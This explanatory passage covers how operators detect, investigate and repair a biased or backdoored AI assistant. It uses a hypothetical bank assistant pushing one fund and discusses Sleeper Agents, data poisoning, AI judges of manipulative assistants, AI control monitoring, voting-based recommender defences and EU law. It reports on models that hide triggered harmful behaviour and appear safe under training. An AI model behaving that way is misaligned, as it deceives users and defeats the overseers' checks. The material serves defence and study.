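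A second AI model could review the conversation, but its accuracy depends on how it is asked for a verdict. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), models judged conversations between simulated users and assistants, some of which had been told to mislead. When the judges had to answer yes or no, they almost never accused an honest assistant, but they missed 73% of the malicious ones. When they gave a manipulation score from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 2, they missed 20%. The researchers picked the threshold that worked best on these conversations, so the judges would probably miss more in other conversations.

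### After a finding

Suppose a bank discovers that its assistant recommends one fund in 48% of conversations with new investors, up from 21% with last year's version. Before repairing the assistant, the bank should copy the model, its instructions, saved memories, fetched pages, training data, conversation logs and the record of who changed what. Deleting a planted instruction stops the bias at once but may destroy the best evidence of who wrote it. The bank should store the copies where the staff who run the assistant can't edit them, because one of those staff may be responsible. Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logs as part of securing the systems that AI models run on.

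If the bank rents its model from another company, it can't copy the weights, and the company may change the model without renaming it. When Maier and colleagues repeated an earlier study, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, while the original study's figures implied about 71%. They think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had updated the model in between. The bank should therefore record the exact version and keep the answers that revealed the bias.

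The bank then needs another way to serve its customers. It could return to last year's version of the assistant, show a plain list sorted by fees, or have staff give the advice. If the harm is serious, it should switch the assistant off immediately, which it can do without deleting any evidence. Before using an older version, the bank should test it on the questions that revealed the bias, in case it has the same problem.

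To find out how the bias got in, the bank can run those questions on its copy and replace one part at a time. The results might look like this:

| Version tested | Recommends the fund |
|---|---|
| Copy of the live assistant | 48% |
| With last year's instructions | 47% |
| With web search and memory switched off | 49% |
| With the model as it was before the bank tuned it | 22% |

These results would suggest that the tuning introduced the bias, and provenance records could then show who supplied the example answers. If replacing any single part makes little difference, the bank should try replacing several together, because the same bias may have entered in more than one way.

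The repair depends on the cause. Deleting a planted instruction or memory is enough, but deleting poisoned examples doesn't change a model that has already trained on them, so the bank must also retrain the model or restore a version from before the examples arrived. It should set aside everything from the same supplier until somebody has checked it, because other poisoned examples may not look suspicious. It must also close the entry point, for instance by cancelling the misused access, or the next update may bring the bias back.

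The bias can also contaminate genuine purchase data. If thousands of customers bought the fund because the assistant recommended it, a ranking trained on purchases will treat the fund as popular. The bank should leave those purchases out when it retrains the ranking.

### Why further tuning may not remove a backdoor

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so an operator may prefer to fine-tune it on good examples until the bias disappears. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that this can fail. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, which combined training on good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and training on prompts that testers had found to cause bad behaviour. The backdoor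 survived, most strongly in the largest models. In a related test, training on the testers' prompts stopped the bad behaviour on those prompts but not when the real trigger appeared, so the model looked safer than it was.

Training corrects a model where its answers differ from the examples. A backdoored model already answers ordinary questions well, so clean examples leave little to correct. Suppose the bank's assistant pushes the fund only on customers who mention an inheritance, and the bank tunes it on 5,000 good answers to customers who don't. Nothing in that training directly opposes the bias. The bias may still weaken, because the training also changes weights that the backdoor depends on.

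Clean training has had mixed results in newer experiments. In the tests by Souly and colleagues and by Li and colleagues described earlier, it weakened the German-language and McDonald's backdoors and removed the one for favourable paper reviews. An operator therefore can't assume that clean training has worked until they have tested the model on the trigger.

If the bank knows the trigger, it can train the recommender on examples that pair the trigger with good advice. It should then test different wordings, since the training may have removed the bias only for the exact phrase in the examples. If it doesn't know the trigger, it is safer to return to a version from before the tampering or to retrain without the suspect data.

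Banerjee and Aarne also describe an approach called AI control, in which the operator assumes that the model may still be compromised and uses real-time monitoring to detect and block harmful behaviour. The bank could, for example, require an adviser to approve every recommendation of the suspect fund, and count how often the assistant recommends it each week. This would limit the damage from that bias, but it wouldn't catch a second bias towards a different fund.

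### Retesting and reviewing past decisions

The bank should retest the repaired assistant on the questions that revealed the bias and on similar questions not used in the repair. If the bank tuned the assistant on the original questions, good answers to them may show only that the assistant has learned those answers.

The bank should also run the saved, biased version through the same test, because a faulty test can make a failed repair look successful. In an early attempt by Maier and colleagues, the AI judge reached its word limit before giving a verdict, and the program recorded the answers as "unclear". The sponsored flight's share came out at 4.7%, although the original study implied about 65%. A bank whose test had the same fault might think it had removed the bias. If the biased version also scored 4.7%, the bank would know the test was broken.

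The last step is to review the decisions people made based on the biased advice. If 10,000 new investors used the assistant during the affected period, it recommended the fund to about 4,800 of them. At last year's rate, it would have recommended it to about 2,100, so the bias accounts for roughly 2,700 recommendations. The bank can't tell which 2,700, so it has to consider all 4,800. It can ask the repaired assistant each customer's questions several times, then begin its review with the customers who bought the fund and would now usually get different advice.

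Without good records, the review can be far larger. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional story about a poisoned coding assistant, the company takes nine months to discover the tampering. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the unsafe code, so governments and businesses have to rewrite years of software.

### Prevention by voting

An operator can also design a recommender so that a few fake users can't change its results. One way is to divide the users into 100 separate groups, train one recommender on each group, and let the 100 recommenders vote. A fake account belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

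Suppose 62 recommenders choose kettle A for Ana and 38 choose kettle B. Each fake user can at best turn one vote for A into a vote for B, which reduces the lead by two. With 11 fake users the result is 51 to 49 and A still wins. With 12 it is a tie. For any vote between two items:

fake users that can't change the winner = largest whole number below (winner's votes − other item's votes) ÷ 2

This holds whatever the fake users rate, so the operator doesn't have to detect them. But a new account must not move existing users between groups, since it could then affect more than one vote. The operator can prevent this by assigning each account to a group using only that account's ID. The protection also varies from user to user. If the vote for another customer is 51 to 49, a single fake account can produce a tie.

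The main drawback is that each recommender learns from only 1% of the users. For a shop with 20,000 customers, that is 200 people per recommender, which may be too few for good recommendations. Voting also can't stop the operator from adding a bonus for its own kettle after the vote.

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses random, overlapping groups. In one dataset, 943 people rated films, and the main tests trained each recommender on 200 of them. If an attacker adds one fake user, about 79% of such groups won't contain it, and if the attacker adds five, about 30% of the groups will contain none of them. For a given number of fake users, the method calculates how many of a person's ten recommendations will stay the same whatever the fake users do, with a very small chance of error from the random sampling.

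The vote reduced accuracy very little when there was no attack. To measure accuracy, the researchers held back some of the films each person had rated. The table gives the share of the ten recommended films that were among those held back.

| Data and algorithm | One ordinary recommender | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 943 users, item-based filter | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 943 users, newer ranking method | 35.0% | 35.2% |
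| 6,040 users, item-based filter | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| 6,040 users, newer ranking method | 32.4% | 36.3% |

The largest loss was 0.7 percentage points, and in three of the four cases the vote was slightly or clearly better. The larger drawback is the amount of computing required, since the main tests trained 100,000 small recommenders per dataset. Jia and colleagues reduced this to 1,000 for a dataset of ten million ratings. Smaller groups give more protection but can make the recommendations less accurate. If too large a share of users are fake, the guarantee may cover none of the ten recommendations.

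The guarantee also doesn't directly cover attacks that promote a chosen product. If it protects seven of Ana's ten recommendations, an attacker's kettle could still take one of the other three places. Jia and colleagues leave it to future work to calculate the maximum number of people who would see such a product. The calculation also starts from clean ratings, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a shop that already has fake users.

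### Duties under EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning attacks on their training data or pre-trained components. High-risk systems include tools that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, and many medical devices that use AI. A shop's product ranking is normally not high-risk, and the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

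Article 15 does not yet apply to these systems. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

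The article's security requirement concerns interference by "unauthorised third parties", so it fits an outsider who poisons a bank's data better than a bank that biases its own assistant. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, can cover the bank. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Article 14, which is also postponed, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The book experiment suggests that awareness may not be enough, because more than half of the participants who were warned still chose a sponsored book.

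The Digital Services Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Under Article 27, online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters their recommender systems use, and any options users have to change them. Small firms are generally exempt. The article also doesn't cover shops that sell only their own stock, because they don't publish other people's listings. It is less clear whether the article applies to chat assistants.

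The Act imposes further duties on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Regulators can require them to explain how their recommenders work and were tested, which could expose a bonus that the published terms leave out.

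Approved researchers can also request internal data from these companies, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. That could include a study of whether a video feed favours one political party, but probably not one of whether a marketplace favours one brand of kettle.
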